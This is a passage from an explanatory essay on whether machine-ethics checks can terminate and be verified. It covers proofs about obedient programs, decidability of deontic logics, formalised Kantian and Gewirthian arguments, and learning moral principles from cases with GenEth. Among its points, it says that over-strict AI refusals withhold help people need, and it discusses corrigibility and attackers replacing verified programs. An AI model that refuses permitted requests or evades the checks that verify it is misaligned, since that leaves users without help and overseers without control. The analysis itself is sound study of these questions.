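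Repeated simulation supports a weaker guarantee. If an agent completes 3,000 independent runs without a violation, a tester can be about 95% confident that its violation rate under those conditions is below one in a thousand. That may be enough for a booking assistant, but it is much less reassuring if an attacker can search for the rare input that triggers a violation.

A checker can get an exact answer about a program with no randomness by running it on a given input for the whole period. Pérez-Acle shows that a checker can't always get the answer much faster, because any checker that finishes well before the time limit is wrong about some program built, like the contrary robot, to do the opposite of what the checker predicts.

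### Programs that come with a proof

The main reply to all these theorems is that they concern checkers that must handle any program, whereas a designer can choose which program to write. Melo and colleagues make this point about halting, and it also applies to obedience. Engineers have proved an entire operating-system kernel, the core program that controls a computer's hardware, to be correct. Amer and colleagues explain that such a proof is consistent with Rice's theorem because it covers one system rather than providing a method for judging every system.

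A finite proof can cover infinitely many inputs. Suppose the hospital wants a program that tells callers the time and place of an appointment but never reveals anything from the medical records. The designer gives the program access to the appointment table but not to the records, and makes sure its memory contains no data from the records at the start. She then checks each of the finitely many kinds of instruction in the program. An instruction may read what the caller types, look something up in the appointment table, or copy and combine what is already in memory. None of these can add data from the records to a memory that has none, so the memory never contains such data, however many people call and whatever they ask.

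Such a proof is harder to find for a system that has learned its behaviour from examples. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann cite Charisi and colleagues, who think full formal verification is probably unrealistic, partly because such systems contain non-symbolic components and partly because they are complex. Better methods may reduce this practical difficulty. A designer can also put a learned system behind a small gateway and prove something about the gateway. For instance, the appointment program could use a language model to understand callers, provided that the model too has no access to the records.

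Nayebi doubts that people will restrict themselves to agents that are easy to verify. He may be right, but the theorems don't prevent them from doing so. His worry about attackers is harder to answer, because a proof about the original program doesn't apply to a replacement installed by an attacker. The hospital would need to protect the installed program or set its computers to run only programs that have a valid proof.

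Pérez-Acle ran simulations on 2.2 million random programs and on programs built to defeat a checker, and found that checkers have difficulty mainly with the latter. This is mildly encouraging, but people do not write moral software at random, so the result may not apply to it.

### Does the formal rule capture the moral one?

A man might call the hospital and ask when his neighbour Ben has his next appointment. The program replies, "Tuesday at ten, on the chemotherapy ward." The man now knows that Ben probably has cancer, even though the program revealed nothing from the medical records and the designer's proof is correct. The proof shows only that the program follows a formal rule against using data from certain files, but the moral rule was to keep patients' illnesses confidential.

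The formal rule can also be too strict. If a paramedic asks whether an unconscious patient is allergic to penicillin, for example, the program will withhold the answer. Amer and colleagues warn against treating refusals as harmless errors, since the withheld information may be what someone needs to avoid danger. McCann agrees that perfect enforcement can't make a bad policy good.

Nayebi gives a formal example of the same gap by proving that corrigibility and benefit to humans are logically independent. An agent that always waits for approval is fully corrigible, but it may do harm every time if its overseer approves everything. To show that his agents are beneficial, he has to assume, among other things, that the overseer is attentive.

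Another checker could compare the formal rule with the moral one only if the moral rule were stated exactly enough to compute with, and people could then ask whether that statement was right. In van Leeuwen and Wiedermann's model, the module represents what a particular observer considers ethical, and two observers' modules may conflict. The hospital can test its formal rule on cases such as Ben's and the paramedic's, and rewrite the rule if it gives the wrong answer. The designer will then have to prove that her program obeys the new rule.

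## Does the search for a proof of a moral principle end?

The clerk who searches for a proof of the promise principle treats ethics as Euclid treated geometry, as a few axioms and whatever follows from them. Whether his search must end depends on which questions the axioms leave undecided and on the language they are written in.

### Questions the axioms leave open

Axioms are usually written in first-order logic, which can express claims about all or some of the things in a domain and the relations between them, such as "every person has a duty to somebody". Stenseke reviews the classic results about it. Kurt Gödel proved in 1929 that its rules of inference are complete, which means that everything that follows from a set of axioms has a proof. The clerk's search will therefore eventually find a proof of any principle that has one. In 1936, Alonzo Church and Turing independently proved that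 no algorithm can determine, for every sentence, whether it is logically valid. Derivability in first-order logic is therefore semi-decidable but not decidable.

A small moral code shows how the search can run on:

1. Every person has a duty to care for somebody older.
2. Nobody is older than themselves.
3. If Ana is older than Ben and Ben is older than Carla, then Ana is older than Carla, and likewise for any other three people.

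The three axioms do not imply that everybody has somebody with a duty to care for them. All three hold in an endless line of people that starts with the youngest, where each person has a duty to care for the next, but nobody has a duty to the first. The principle is false in this case, so it cannot be proved from the axioms, and a clerk who looks for a proof never stops.

Looking for a proof of the opposite at the same time would not help him. If the line is endless in both directions, the axioms still hold and everybody has a younger person with a duty to care for them, so the opposite has no proof either. Both searches run forever because the code proves neither the principle nor its opposite.

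Suppose instead that the axioms settle every question in their language, so that for each sentence P they prove either P or not-P. Then the clerk can use this procedure:

```
for n = 1, 2, 3, and so on:
  write out every proof of at most n characters from the first n axioms
  if one of them proves P, answer "yes" and stop
  if one of them proves not-P, answer "no" and stop
```

Each round ends because there are only finitely many texts of a given length. Some round must produce a proof of P or of not-P, so the whole search ends too. This holds even with infinitely many axioms, provided that a program can list them. Without this condition, somebody could settle every moral question by declaring every moral truth an axiom, but the clerk would have no way to write the axioms down.

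The parallel search can therefore run forever only on a question the axioms leave open. A better search method would not settle such a question, so somebody has to add an axiom or accept that the code has no answer.

Some codes settle every question within their scope. A code for a family of three could name its members, state that they are different people and that the family has no other members, and specify whether each has a duty to each of the others. This would settle every question about who in the family has duties to whom, but none about anyone else. Mojżesz Presburger gave a richer example in 1929, when he showed that a suitable list of axioms settles every first-order question about adding whole numbers.

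### Gödel's theorem and moral axioms

Multiplication changes this. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem applies to any consistent theory whose axioms a program can list and that contains enough arithmetic, roughly the basic laws of adding and multiplying whole numbers. Any such theory has a statement it can neither prove nor disprove. Adding an axiom to settle that statement produces a new theory that also has such a statement.

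A utilitarian theory that multiplies numbers of people by amounts of welfare, with no upper limit on either, could meet these conditions. The theorem doesn't apply to the ten-rule checklist, or to a theory that only counts the five people on a trolley track, because neither contains laws about all whole numbers.

Even where the theorem applies, the open question it supplies is about numbers rather than kindness or loyalty. That question matters morally only if something of value depends on it, as when the engineer's release depends on whether a certain equation has a solution.

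Most moral codes have more ordinary gaps. The code about caring for older people contains no arithmetic, and its question is open because its authors wrote too little. They could close the gap with a fourth axiom. People who cite Gödel to explain why a moral theory doesn't settle some issue should first check whether anyone tried to write the missing axiom.

If the axioms are inconsistent, the parallel search ends on every question. Suppose a code permits keeping any promise and forbids betraying any secret. Ana has promised to tell Ben everything she hears, and Carla tells her a secret. The clerk can then prove both that telling Ben is permitted and that it isn't. In classical logic, anything follows from such a contradiction. From "telling Ben is permitted", the clerk may infer "telling Ben is permitted or torture is permitted". Since he can also prove that telling Ben is not permitted,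 he concludes that torture is permitted. He can prove in the same way that torture isn't permitted, so the search's answer depends only on which proof comes first.

Checking that the axioms are consistent is therefore important, but a search for contradictions has the same weakness as the legislator's search for conflicts in her code. A quicker way to establish consistency is to find a model, an imagined situation in which all the axioms are true. If the model is finite, a program can verify this in finitely many steps. But the code about older people has no finite model, since in any finite group somebody has nobody older to care for. A program that looks for both a contradiction in this code and a finite model of it will find neither.

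### Logics of obligation

Designers can guarantee that the search ends by choosing a less expressive language, such as propositional logic. Propositional logic combines whole statements with "and", "or", "not" and "if", but does not represent the structure inside them, such as a claim about every person. A program can check whether a formula is valid by trying every assignment of true and false to its statements. This always halts, but each added statement doubles the number of assignments to try.

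Modal logic adds an operator for "necessarily", and "necessarily P" is true if P holds in every relevant possible world. Deontic logic, which Georg Henrik von Wright introduced in 1951, is the logic of obligation. In its standard version, "it ought to be that Ana helps" is true if Ana helps in every morally acceptable world.

The standard propositional modal systems are decidable, but Stenseke reports that they are generally intractable. Deciding whether a formula is valid is PSPACE-complete in three common systems, K, T and S4. In a fourth, S5, deciding whether a formula can be true is NP-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems whose solutions a program can check in polynomial time. S5 loses its advantage over the other three when it has to represent several agents. Adding an operator for common knowledge, where everyone knows something, knows that everyone knows it, and so on,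 makes the task harder still, and some inputs then require exponential time.

One way to prove that such a logic is decidable is to run two searches side by side, as Stenseke describes for propositional dynamic logic, a modal logic about what programs do. One search lists the provable formulas, and the other lists finite models and tests the formula in each. One of the searches must succeed, because any formula in this logic that can be true is true in some finite model. First-order logic has no such guarantee, as the code about older people shows.

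Stating a moral theory often requires saying who brings something about. STIT ("seeing to it that") logic was designed for this, and philosophers have extended it with obligations to form deontic STIT. Stenseke cites a 2014 result by François Schwarzentruber and Caroline Semmling that it is undecidable whether a formula can be true in a fragment of STIT used to build deontic STIT. For some languages of this kind, no procedure that is guaranteed to halt can correctly determine, for every code, whether anybody could satisfy it.

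Other versions are decidable. *Automating Agential Reasoning* (2019) gives decision procedures for a family of STIT logics about the choices of individual agents. *Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics* (2024) extends this work to the philosopher John Horty's theory of obligation, in which an agent's duties depend on which of her choices lead to better results whatever others do. Its procedures also produce a certificate that a formula is valid or invalid. These results don't conflict with the undecidable case because they concern different languages. STIT can also describe the choices of groups, and *Ceteris Paribus Structure in Logics of Game Forms* (2013) interprets the group operator to mean that the group makes something true regardless of what the others choose. Allowing unrestricted statements about groups is a known source of undecidability in STIT.

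The tractable systems are even more limited. Stenseke mentions a deontic logic by Guido Governatori and colleagues that handles rules with exceptions in polynomial time, but it can apply "obligatory" and "permitted" only to simple statements and their negations. A hospital with five hundred patients could use it by writing out each rule five hundred times, once for each patient, but couldn't state a single rule covering every patient it will ever have.

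### Rules with exceptions

Ana promised to help her friend move, so most people would accept that she ought to, unless helping would cause serious harm. If she then learns that the hired van has faulty brakes, that conclusion no longer stands. Logicians call reasoning non-monotonic when new information can remove a conclusion. In ordinary deduction, adding a premise never removes a theorem.

Raymond Reiter's default logic (1980) makes Ana's rule precise. If she promised, and everything she knows is consistent with no serious harm following, then she concludes that she ought to help. The second condition holds as long as what she knows can't be used to prove that serious harm will follow, so she doesn't have to prove that helping is harmless.

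But a search can't always confirm that no proof exists. For any sentence Q of first-order logic, we can write a code in which the exception applies if Q is provable, so that the code requires Ana to keep her promise exactly when Q has no proof. If a procedure could confirm every conclusion of every such code, it would confirm every case in which Q has no proof. The clerk's search confirms every case in which Q has one, so the two together would decide first-order logic, which Church and Turing showed to be impossible. So with exceptions of this kind, the question "does the code require this?" is not even semi-decidable.

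Like the legislator, Ana can still reach the right answer in the limit. She can conclude that she ought to help and withdraw that conclusion only if she finds a proof of harm.

This matters for Immanuel Kant's categorical imperative, which tells people to act only on maxims that they could will as universal laws. A maxim is a personal principle of action, such as "I will make a false promise to get money". In *Prospects for a Kantian Machine*, Powers (2006) proposes rule-based ethics for machines partly because "rules are computationally tractable". That is true of the checklist and of Governatori's system, but not of rules in general.

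Powers considers three readings of Kant's test that differ in what a search can establish. On the first, a maxim fails if it leads to a contradiction. In first-order logic, a search can confirm every failure but not every pass. The second uses commonsense reasoning with exceptions, which raises the difficulty with defaults. The third resembles belief revision, in which a reasoner changes what it accepts to keep its beliefs coherent. If the reasoner has to check coherence in first-order logic, that check may never end either. *Deontological Machine Ethics*, an earlier paper by Powers, raises a separate worry about the first reading, that a bare consistency test may forbid only maxims that obviously contradict themselves.

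According to the survey *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (2020), these three readings remained abstract proposals, but other researchers have written a version of the categorical imperative as an answer set program. In answer set programming, a programmer writes rules with exceptions and the computer finds sets of conclusions that fit them. *Rightful Machines* recommends the method for handling conflicts between duties. If the program mentions finitely many people and acts and cannot construct new ones, there are only finitely many sets to try, so the search ends. Designers can therefore allow exceptions and still guarantee halting if they fix the list of people and acts in advance.

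### A machine-checked argument for human rights

Two research projects have used the proof assistant Isabelle to derive moral conclusions. The user writes axioms, definitions and the main steps of an argument, and automatic tools try to fill in the rest. Isabelle's higher-order logic can generalise about properties as well as things. *HOL in HOL* (2026) gives machine-checked proofs that the rules of such a logic are sound and complete. Given the broad notion of a model that completeness requires, a systematic search will therefore eventually find a proof here too if the conclusion follows from the axioms, but it may run forever if the conclusion does not follow.

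Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019), in *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, formalised an argument by the philosopher Alan Gewirth. He claimed that anyone who acts for a purpose must, on pain of contradicting themselves, accept that all agents have a right to freedom and well-being. He called this the Principle of Generic Consistency. The formal proof runs roughly as follows:

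1. I act for some purpose, so I regard that purpose as good.
2. I need freedom and well-being for any purpose whatever, so I must regard them as good too, and necessarily so.
3. What an agent necessarily regards as good ought to come about, if it is possible. So I ought to have freedom and well-being.
4. If something ought to be the case, then it ought to be possible. So it ought to be possible for me to have them.
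5. Somebody interferes with my freedom and well-being exactly when I cannot have them. So nobody ought to interfere, which is what it means for me to have a right to them.
6. Nothing in the argument depended on who I am, so every agent has this right.

People supplied all the general premises in this argument, including what it means to be an agent and how goodness relates to obligation. Work with the prover exposed gaps in Gewirth's version. He had relied on Kant's principle that "ought" implies "can", but the formal proof needed the amended principle in step 4 and explicit premises about goodness and interference. The automatic tools suggested some intermediate steps and could prove each smaller step by themselves.

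Isabelle's Nitpick tool, which searches for finite models, then showed that the axioms are consistent. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller had set it to look for a model with exactly one individual, two possible worlds and one context in which somebody speaks. Only finitely many candidates have that size, so the search was certain to end.

An ordinary laptop can verify the finished proof in less than a second, but checking a proof is easier than finding one. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller don't report how long the automatic tools searched or what time limit they had. By default, Nitpick and the external provers that Isabelle calls stop after about half a minute. A user whose search runs out of time knows only that the tool found nothing, and may try a smaller step or look for a missing premise.

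The proof shows that the conclusion follows from the premises, so critics of Gewirth now have to say which premise they reject. Step 3 is an obvious candidate. An egoist might agree that he ought to protect his own freedom but deny that anyone else ought to respect it. The formal language cannot express this difference, because its "ought" applies to states of affairs and doesn't specify whose duty it is to bring them about. "I ought to pursue my freedom" and "it ought to be that I am free" become the same formula. Much of the old dispute about Gewirth concerns whether an agent can infer the second from the first, and the proof doesn't test that inference.

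### Automating Kant

Singh's *Automated Kantian Ethics* (2022) adds Kant's test as an axiom to a deontic logic that others had already encoded in Isabelle. In this logic, obligations are relative to circumstances, as in "given that Ana promised, she ought to help". Singh presents this as an answer to the problem of exceptions that Powers had raised. An obligation can hold in one set of circumstances and lapse in a narrower one, yet adding an axiom never removes a theorem. A search can therefore still confirm every conclusion that follows from the axioms, but somebody has to write the exceptions into the circumstances beforehand.

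Singh represents a maxim as a set of circumstances, an act and a goal. Following the philosopher Christine Korsgaard, she counts a maxim as prohibited if it would no longer achieve its goal when everybody followed it. To show that lying is wrong, she defined lying so that the liar's goal requires somebody to believe a falsehood, and assumed that if everyone utters a certain falsehood, nobody will believe it. Isabelle then proved that lying is prohibited. It also proved that joking is permissible, given a definition on which joking doesn't require anyone to believe the joke.

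The printed proof about lying uses neither the definition of a lie nor the premise about trust. It relies mainly on the assumption that the maxim is "well-formed". Singh added this condition after finding that her axiom becomes inconsistent if it covers maxims such as "when I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast to eat breakfast". Informally, the condition is that the circumstances do not already contain the act or the goal. Its formal version negates "if the circumstances hold, the person does the act". In this logic, that conditional is false only where the circumstances hold and the person does *not* do the act.

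Singh assumes that the maxim is well-formed for every person in every possible world, which implies that nobody ever does the act. The test is whether the goal fails if everybody follows the maxim. Since nobody follows it, this conditional is automatically true, and the maxim counts as prohibited. Under the same assumptions, Isabelle could also prove that it is wrong to open an umbrella in the rain to stay dry.

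The proof about joking starts from the same assumption, so these steps would also make joking prohibited. If "permissible" means "not prohibited", the assumptions about joking contradict the axiom, and Isabelle could prove anything from them together, as the clerk could from Ana's conflicting duties. Nitpick found a model of the axiom with one world and two people, so the axiom is consistent by itself, and any contradiction comes from what the individual proofs assume.

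Singh also tested her system for eight features that a Kantian theory should have. It passed all eight tests, while the underlying logic passed none and an earlier formalisation by Moshe Kroy passed two. Several tests check that the system can prohibit wrong acts, but none checks that it permits a harmless one, so an axiom that prohibits too much could still pass. A weaker condition, that the circumstances *could* hold without the act, would be closer to her English description. Somebody would then have to check that the axiom is still consistent and still implies that lying is wrong.

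Singh's third case has a similar feature, as she points out. A murderer asks where his victim is hiding, and Isabelle proves that lying to him is permissible. Singh supplied three premises, including that people don't believe a statement they take to be a lie, but the proof didn't use them. She reports no time limits for any of these searches, and a limit would not have exposed the problem, because the searches succeeded.

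### Proving that an act is permitted

In *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (2026), the most direct successor to Singh's work, Olson tries to represent more fully how an act causes its goal. In one example, Karli considers making a false promise to repay Jan in order to get money for travel. To test this maxim in Olson's logic, Karli supposes that everyone who wants travel money makes a false promise to somebody, and that she acts on the maxim too. If this leads to a contradiction, the maxim is impermissible.

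Olson supplies three facts: somebody else also wants travel money, a promise brings in money only if the person hearing it believes it, and people believe such promises only if nobody makes false ones. In the imagined world, the other person who wants travel money makes a false promise, so nobody believes Karli's promise and it can't get her the money. But in acting on her maxim, Karli assumes it will, which is the contradiction. Olson gives similar proofs against murdering a rival for a job and against never helping anyone.

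The third fact is much too strong, because real lenders still trust borrowers even though some lie. Olson acknowledges that promising can survive occasional abuse, and plans to add terms such as "few" and "most". He also assumes that somebody has described the act properly. If Karli describes the murder as destroying a collection of cells, the test may permit it.

All three of Olson's formal proofs establish that something is impermissible. If a maxim leads to a contradiction, a search can be sure to find it eventually. A maxim is permissible if no contradiction follows, and a search for contradictions can't confirm that in general. Olson adds a default rule that a maxim is impermissible if nobody can prove it permissible, but to apply this rule, a machine would also have to establish that no proof exists.

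Olson's one permitted case is a surgeon who cuts into a willing patient to save the patient's life. Olson argues informally that universalising this maxim produces no contradiction, but doesn't prove it. He could prove it with a finite model, which would describe a small world where every surgeon acts on the maxim, all the background facts hold, and the operations still save lives. To use such models, he would first have to specify exactly when sentences about willing and causing are true, which he leaves for future work.

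## Does learning principles from cases ever finish?

The formal versions of Gewirth's argument and Kant's test rest on general premises that a critic can reject. Ethicists who reject each other's premises often still agree about particular cases, so some researchers start from those cases and have a program look for a principle that fits them. *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) describes a program that does this in dialogue with ethicists. Each run ends if the set of cases is finite and consistent. But if new cases keep arriving, nobody may be able to tell whether the latest principle will have to change again.

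### How GenEth turns cases into a principle

The main example is a car that can take control from its driver. The ethicists name the features that matter morally, which here are preventing collisions, staying in lane, respecting the driver's autonomy, keeping to the speed limit and preventing harm to people. Each feature creates a duty. Every act gets a whole number for each duty, positive if the act fulfils the duty and negative if it violates it.

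Suppose the driver drifts in and out of his lane with nothing ahead. Taking control scores 1 for staying in lane and −1 for autonomy, while leaving him in control scores −1 and 1. The ethicists judge that the car should take control. GenEth subtracts the scores of the worse act from those of the better one, which gives 2 for lane and −2 for autonomy, and stores the result as a positive case. It also stores the reverse, −2 and 2, as a negative case, because leaving him in control is not the better act. The six driving cases look like this:

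| Situation | Better act | Collision | Lane | Autonomy | Speed | Harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object | leave | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Driver drifts in and out of lane, nothing ahead | take control | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3. Driver speeds to take a passenger to hospital | leave | 0 | 0 | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| 4. Driver brakes for a hay bale with a vehicle close behind | take control | 1 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 4 |
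| 5. Driver speeds greatly for no apparent reason | take control | 0 | 0 | −2 | 4 | 0 |
| 6. Driver is about to hit a person and has not braked | take control | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 2 |

A principle is a list of clauses, each of which sets minimums for these differences. One act is preferable to another if the differences between them satisfy at least one clause. GenEth finds the clauses by inductive logic programming, a kind of machine learning that derives logical rules from positive and negative examples:

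1. Start with the most general clause, whose minimums are so low that every case satisfies it.
2. Make it more specific by raising the minimums until no negative case satisfies it.
3. If this leaves some positive cases uncovered, make the principle more general by adding another clause. Raise the new clause's minimums until it covers no negative case but still covers at least one of the positive cases left over.
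4. Repeat step 3 until every positive case satisfies some clause.

After the first case, GenEth needs only one clause, which requires an autonomy difference of at least −1. The second case doesn't fit, because the right act there is worse for autonomy by 2. GenEth therefore moves to two clauses. An act is now preferable if its lane and autonomy differences are both at least −1, or if its lane difference is at least 1. The third case already fits this principle and changes nothing. After all six cases, an act is preferable to another if at least one of these lines is true:

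```
lane at least 1
collision at least 1
harm at least 1
speed at least 1, and harm at least -1
lane, autonomy, speed and harm all at least -1
```

("Harm" stands for preventing harm, so a high score is good.)

Such a run must end. The range of scores in these six cases allows 9 × 5 × 5 × 9 × 9 = 18,225 possible clauses. Each clause has to cover a positive case that the earlier ones missed, so six cases need at most six clauses. Even a search that tried every possible clause each time would end after at most 6 × 18,225 = 109,350 attempts.

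The argument assumes that a suitable clause exists. A clause that covers a positive case also covers every case that scores at least as high on every duty, so the search fails if one of those cases is negative. Otherwise, a suitable clause always exists, because the positive case's own scores can serve as the clause's minimums.

Even a run that is certain to end may take too long, and Stenseke includes learning among the sources of intractability. Twenty duties with nine possible differences each would allow about 12 quintillion clauses, and a computer that tried a billion per second would need about 385 years to try them all. Turning each positive case's own scores into a clause is quicker, but the resulting principle gives little guidance on cases that nobody has judged yet.

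### Do ethicists agree with the result?

Anderson and Anderson used GenEth to derive principles for four kinds of decision: reminding patients to take medication, asking patients to reconsider a refusal of treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. They then gave five ethicists 28 multiple-choice questions and compared their answers with GenEth's. The ethicists' answers matched the program's in 123 of 140 cases (about 88%). All five agreed with it on 17 questions, and a majority did on the other 11. Agreement was lowest on questions about patients who refuse treatment.

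This is weaker evidence than it looks. One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with the program on every question. Without that person's answers, agreement falls to 95 of 112, or 85%. GenEth had also learned its principles from about 60% of the cases in the questions. The program fits those cases by design, so agreement about them shows that other ethicists share the original verdicts, but not that the program generalises well. In the driving test, only two of the eight questions were new, and both were close to old ones.

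In *Against the moral Turing test*, Arnold and Scheutz (2016) argue that comparing answers in this way is not enough to evaluate a machine. They recommend systems that represent their norms explicitly, so that people can verify them. GenEth does produce a principle people can read, and reading it reveals a problem that the 28 questions did not reveal.

Suppose a driver swerves out of his lane to avoid a child, and the car could take control only by steering back into the lane. Taking control scores 2 higher for staying in lane, 2 lower for autonomy and 4 lower for preventing harm. Taking control is preferable under the first line of the principle, but leaving the driver in control is preferable under the third. GenEth treats two acts as equally good if each counts as preferable to the other, so the principle doesn't favor sparing the child. An ethicist could correct this by entering the example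 as a seventh case, which would force GenEth to tighten the first line. Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that six cases are few and expect further cases to refine the principle. The run on the first six still ended properly, with a principle that fits all of them.

### New cases and conflicting cases

When a new case arrives, GenEth searches again from the most general principle, using all the cases so far. If the features and the range of scores never changed, these revisions would also end. Leaving out the one where the acts score the same on every feature, the 18,225 possible sets of differences form 9,112 pairs of a case and its reverse. A case that GenEth already has can't force another change, so new cases could force at most 9,112 revisions.

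An earlier system, MedEthEx, was built by Anderson, Anderson and Armen to advise on a type of medical dilemma in which three duties can combine in only 18 ways. Four training cases were enough for it to learn a principle that covered the rest. Ethicists could check its verdicts on all 18 combinations in an afternoon, and would then know that it had nothing left to learn within that scheme.

The scheme itself may have to change, though. Suppose a second driver weaves in and out of his lane with nothing ahead, and the scores match those of case 2, but the ethicists say that the car should leave him alone because he is making room for an ambulance behind him. No principle stated in terms of the five duties can fit both verdicts. GenEth detects the contradiction and prompts the ethicists for help. If both verdicts are right, Anderson and Anderson reason, the cases must differ in an unrecorded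 feature or in the degree of a recorded one. The ethicists might add a duty to make way for emergency vehicles and run the program again.

Cases can also conflict when their scores differ. Suppose the ethicists approve of overriding a driver when this scores 1 higher on lane and 2 lower on autonomy, but disapprove when it scores 2 higher on lane and only 1 lower on autonomy. Any clause that allows the first override also allows the second, so GenEth can't fit both verdicts until somebody explains what makes the second case different.

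The program can't invent the missing distinction, and there is no guarantee that the ethicists will find it. They may have to withdraw a verdict. If they disagree, Anderson and Anderson think that machines should not make the decision. Each new feature also adds possible cases, so the limit of 9,112 revisions no longer applies. Nobody knows how many features a complete account of ethics would need, or whether the number is finite.

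### Learning without knowing when it is finished

In 1967, Gold used the idea of convergence in the limit to study how somebody could learn a language from examples. The learner receives an endless series of sentences, in which every sentence of the language appears at least once, and revises her guess about the language after each one. She succeeds if her guesses eventually settle on the right language. In this theory, a language is a set of sentences, so the theory works equally well for a set of permissible acts.

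Suppose every act has a harm level, which is a whole number from 1 up, and an act is permissible exactly when its level is at most some number k. An apprentice who doesn't know k sees one permitted act a day, and every permitted level comes up sooner or later. She always guesses that k is the highest level she has seen. If k is 7, her guess reaches 7 on the first day she sees an act of level 7 and never changes again. The same method works for every finite k.

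The apprentice can never announce that she has finished. When her guess reaches 7, everything she has seen is also compatible with a limit of 8 or 800. *Language Identification in the Limit* (Shafer, 2021) explains that in Gold's model, the teacher never tells the learner whether a guess is correct. Setting a deadline for finishing doesn't help either, because the examples that would correct her guess may come after it. *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science* (Johnson, 2004) points out that if two candidates share some examples, the learner may see only those examples for any length of time. For instance, the apprentice might spend her first thousand days watching acts of level 3 or below.

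Now add the possibility that there is no limit at all, so that every act is permissible. No learner can then succeed on every possibility from permitted acts alone. Johnson's proof of the general theorem, applied to this example, lets a teacher choose the acts so as to defeat any given learner:

1. Show acts of level 1 until the learner guesses that the limit is 1.
2. Then show acts of levels 1 and 2 until the learner guesses that the limit is 2, then acts of levels 1 to 3, and so on.
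3. If the learner never guesses some limit n when its turn comes, keep showing acts of levels 1 to n forever. These are exactly the acts that a limit of n permits, so the learner fails to learn that limit.
4. If the learner guesses every limit in turn, the acts eventually include every level. The right answer is then "no limit", but the learner's guesses never settle.

The proof covers every method of turning examples into guesses, including methods that no algorithm can carry out. It applies to a human apprentice as well as a program, and a better memory or a preference for cautious guesses doesn't help. The difficulty is therefore separate from the halting problem. It also doesn't depend on how complicated a principle is, since "everything is permissible" is as simple as a principle can be.

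Because each candidate permits everything the stricter ones permit, a learner who settles on too permissive a principle will never see a permitted act that refutes it. Shafer calls this over-generalisation. Dana Angluin proved that learning from permitted cases requires every candidate to have a finite "telltale" set of permitted cases that no stricter candidate permits in full. For a limit of 7, a single act of level 7 is enough. "No limit" has no telltale set, because any finite collection of acts has a highest level, and a limit at that level permits them all.

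The apprentice can solve her problem if she also sees forbidden cases. Suppose that every level comes up sooner or later and somebody tells her whether each act is permitted. She can guess "no limit" until she sees a forbidden act, and after that guess the highest permitted level she has seen. If there is no limit, she is right from the start but never knows it. If the limit is k, she will eventually see both a permitted act of level k and some forbidden act, and from then on she will guess k. She knows that she has finished once she has seen, for example, that level 7 is permitted and level 8 is forbidden.

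GenEth has the advantage of learning from negative cases, because every verdict that one act is better than another also supplies one. Someone who learns only by watching decent colleagues has much less to learn from, because those colleagues mostly do what is permitted.

Even with both kinds of cases, whether the learner succeeds depends on the range of candidates. If a program can list the candidates, each as a total procedure, the learner can always guess the first one that fits all the cases so far. This works because some case eventually rules out each wrong candidate listed before the right one. But no program can list all total procedures and nothing else. Johnson reports Gold's proof that no algorithm can learn every decidable rule, even from examples of both kinds.

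A learner who only needs to act rightly can sometimes do so without identifying the principle. Kleinberg and Mullainathan ask a similar question in *Language Generation in the Limit*: whether a learner can produce valid new sentences of an unknown language from examples. The corresponding question for the apprentice is easy to answer. If she never does anything more harmful than an act she has seen permitted, she never does wrong, whether or not there is a limit. However, she may avoid many acts that are permissible.

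### Stopping after enough cases

Gold's learner has to be exactly right in the end, whatever order the examples come in. A learner who accepts a small risk of error, and who sees cases drawn at random, can fix in advance when to stop. Schapire and Mittal (2013), in *COS 511*, a set of lecture notes from Princeton, prove the basic result. Let H be the number of candidate principles, ε the error rate the learner will accept on new cases, and δ the accepted chance of ending up with a worse principle than that. A learner who picks any candidate that fits all of m cases meets both tolerances if

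m ≥ (ln H + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

In the proof, a candidate is bad if it is wrong about more than a fraction ε of cases. A bad candidate fits one random case with probability below 1 − ε, so it fits m independent cases with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most H bad candidates, so the chance that any of them fits all m cases is at most H·e^(−εm). This is at most δ if m satisfies the formula.

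With 1,000 candidates and both tolerances at 0.05, the formula gives 198.07, so 199 cases suffice. The learner collects them, tests each candidate and picks one that fits. This takes at most 199,000 tests, and the procedure halts if every test does. The learner can then be 95% confident that the chosen principle is wrong about no more than 5% of new cases from the same source. Because the formula uses the logarithm of H, a million candidates would require only 337 cases. Lowering the accepted error rate to 1% increases the number of cases more, to 991 for 1,000 candidates.

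The formula applies only to a finite number of candidates, but Schapire and Mittal show that some infinite families are learnable too, such as thresholds on a line. There are infinitely many thresholds, but they can divide m cases into permitted and forbidden in only m + 1 ways, so most of them are interchangeable for those cases.

The apprentice's harm limits are thresholds of this kind. Suppose her cases come at random, and she still guesses the highest permitted level she has seen. Her only mistakes are to forbid permissible acts above that level. If such acts made up more than 5% of all cases, the chance of meeting none in 60 random cases would be less than 5%. So 60 cases are enough for the same tolerances, even if there is no limit to find. Her guess may then keep rising forever, which counts as failure by Gold's standard, but after 60 cases we can be 95% confident that it is wrong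 about at most 5% of the cases she may meet.

### Do moral cases meet the assumptions?

The bound assumes that the cases are independent draws from a fixed distribution. Moral philosophers instead choose cases because they are hard, or because they differ from an earlier case in one respect, as the versions of the trolley problem do. Court cases are also a poor sample of how people behave, because people rarely go to court over conduct that everybody accepts. A random sample of the decisions that a particular hospital or car faces would be closer to what the theorem requires.

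Even a good sample can go out of date. Driving cases from 2014 may differ from those that arise once most cars can take over from their drivers. Adopting a principle learned from the older cases can also change later ones, if drivers pay less attention because they expect the car to step in.

The learner also has to fix the candidate principles before seeing the cases, whereas ethicists using GenEth add features when cases don't fit. Even if we ignore this, take the final five duties as given, and consider only principles with at most five clauses, the bound requires 1,041 random cases. Anderson and Anderson used six that they had chosen as illustrations, so the theorem guarantees nothing about the driving principle.

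A further assumption is that the verdicts are correct. GenEth takes its verdicts from a consensus of ethicists, and if they all make the same mistake, it will learn a principle that reproduces the mistake. The bound then limits how often the principle departs from the consensus, but not how often it is wrong.

Finally, the error rate counts every mistake equally. A car could respond wrongly every time a child runs into the road and still be right in more than 95% of cases, because such events are rare. Designers can sample dangerous situations separately and set a much lower error rate for them, but they then need far more examples of situations that seldom occur.

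### What if no finite principle fits?

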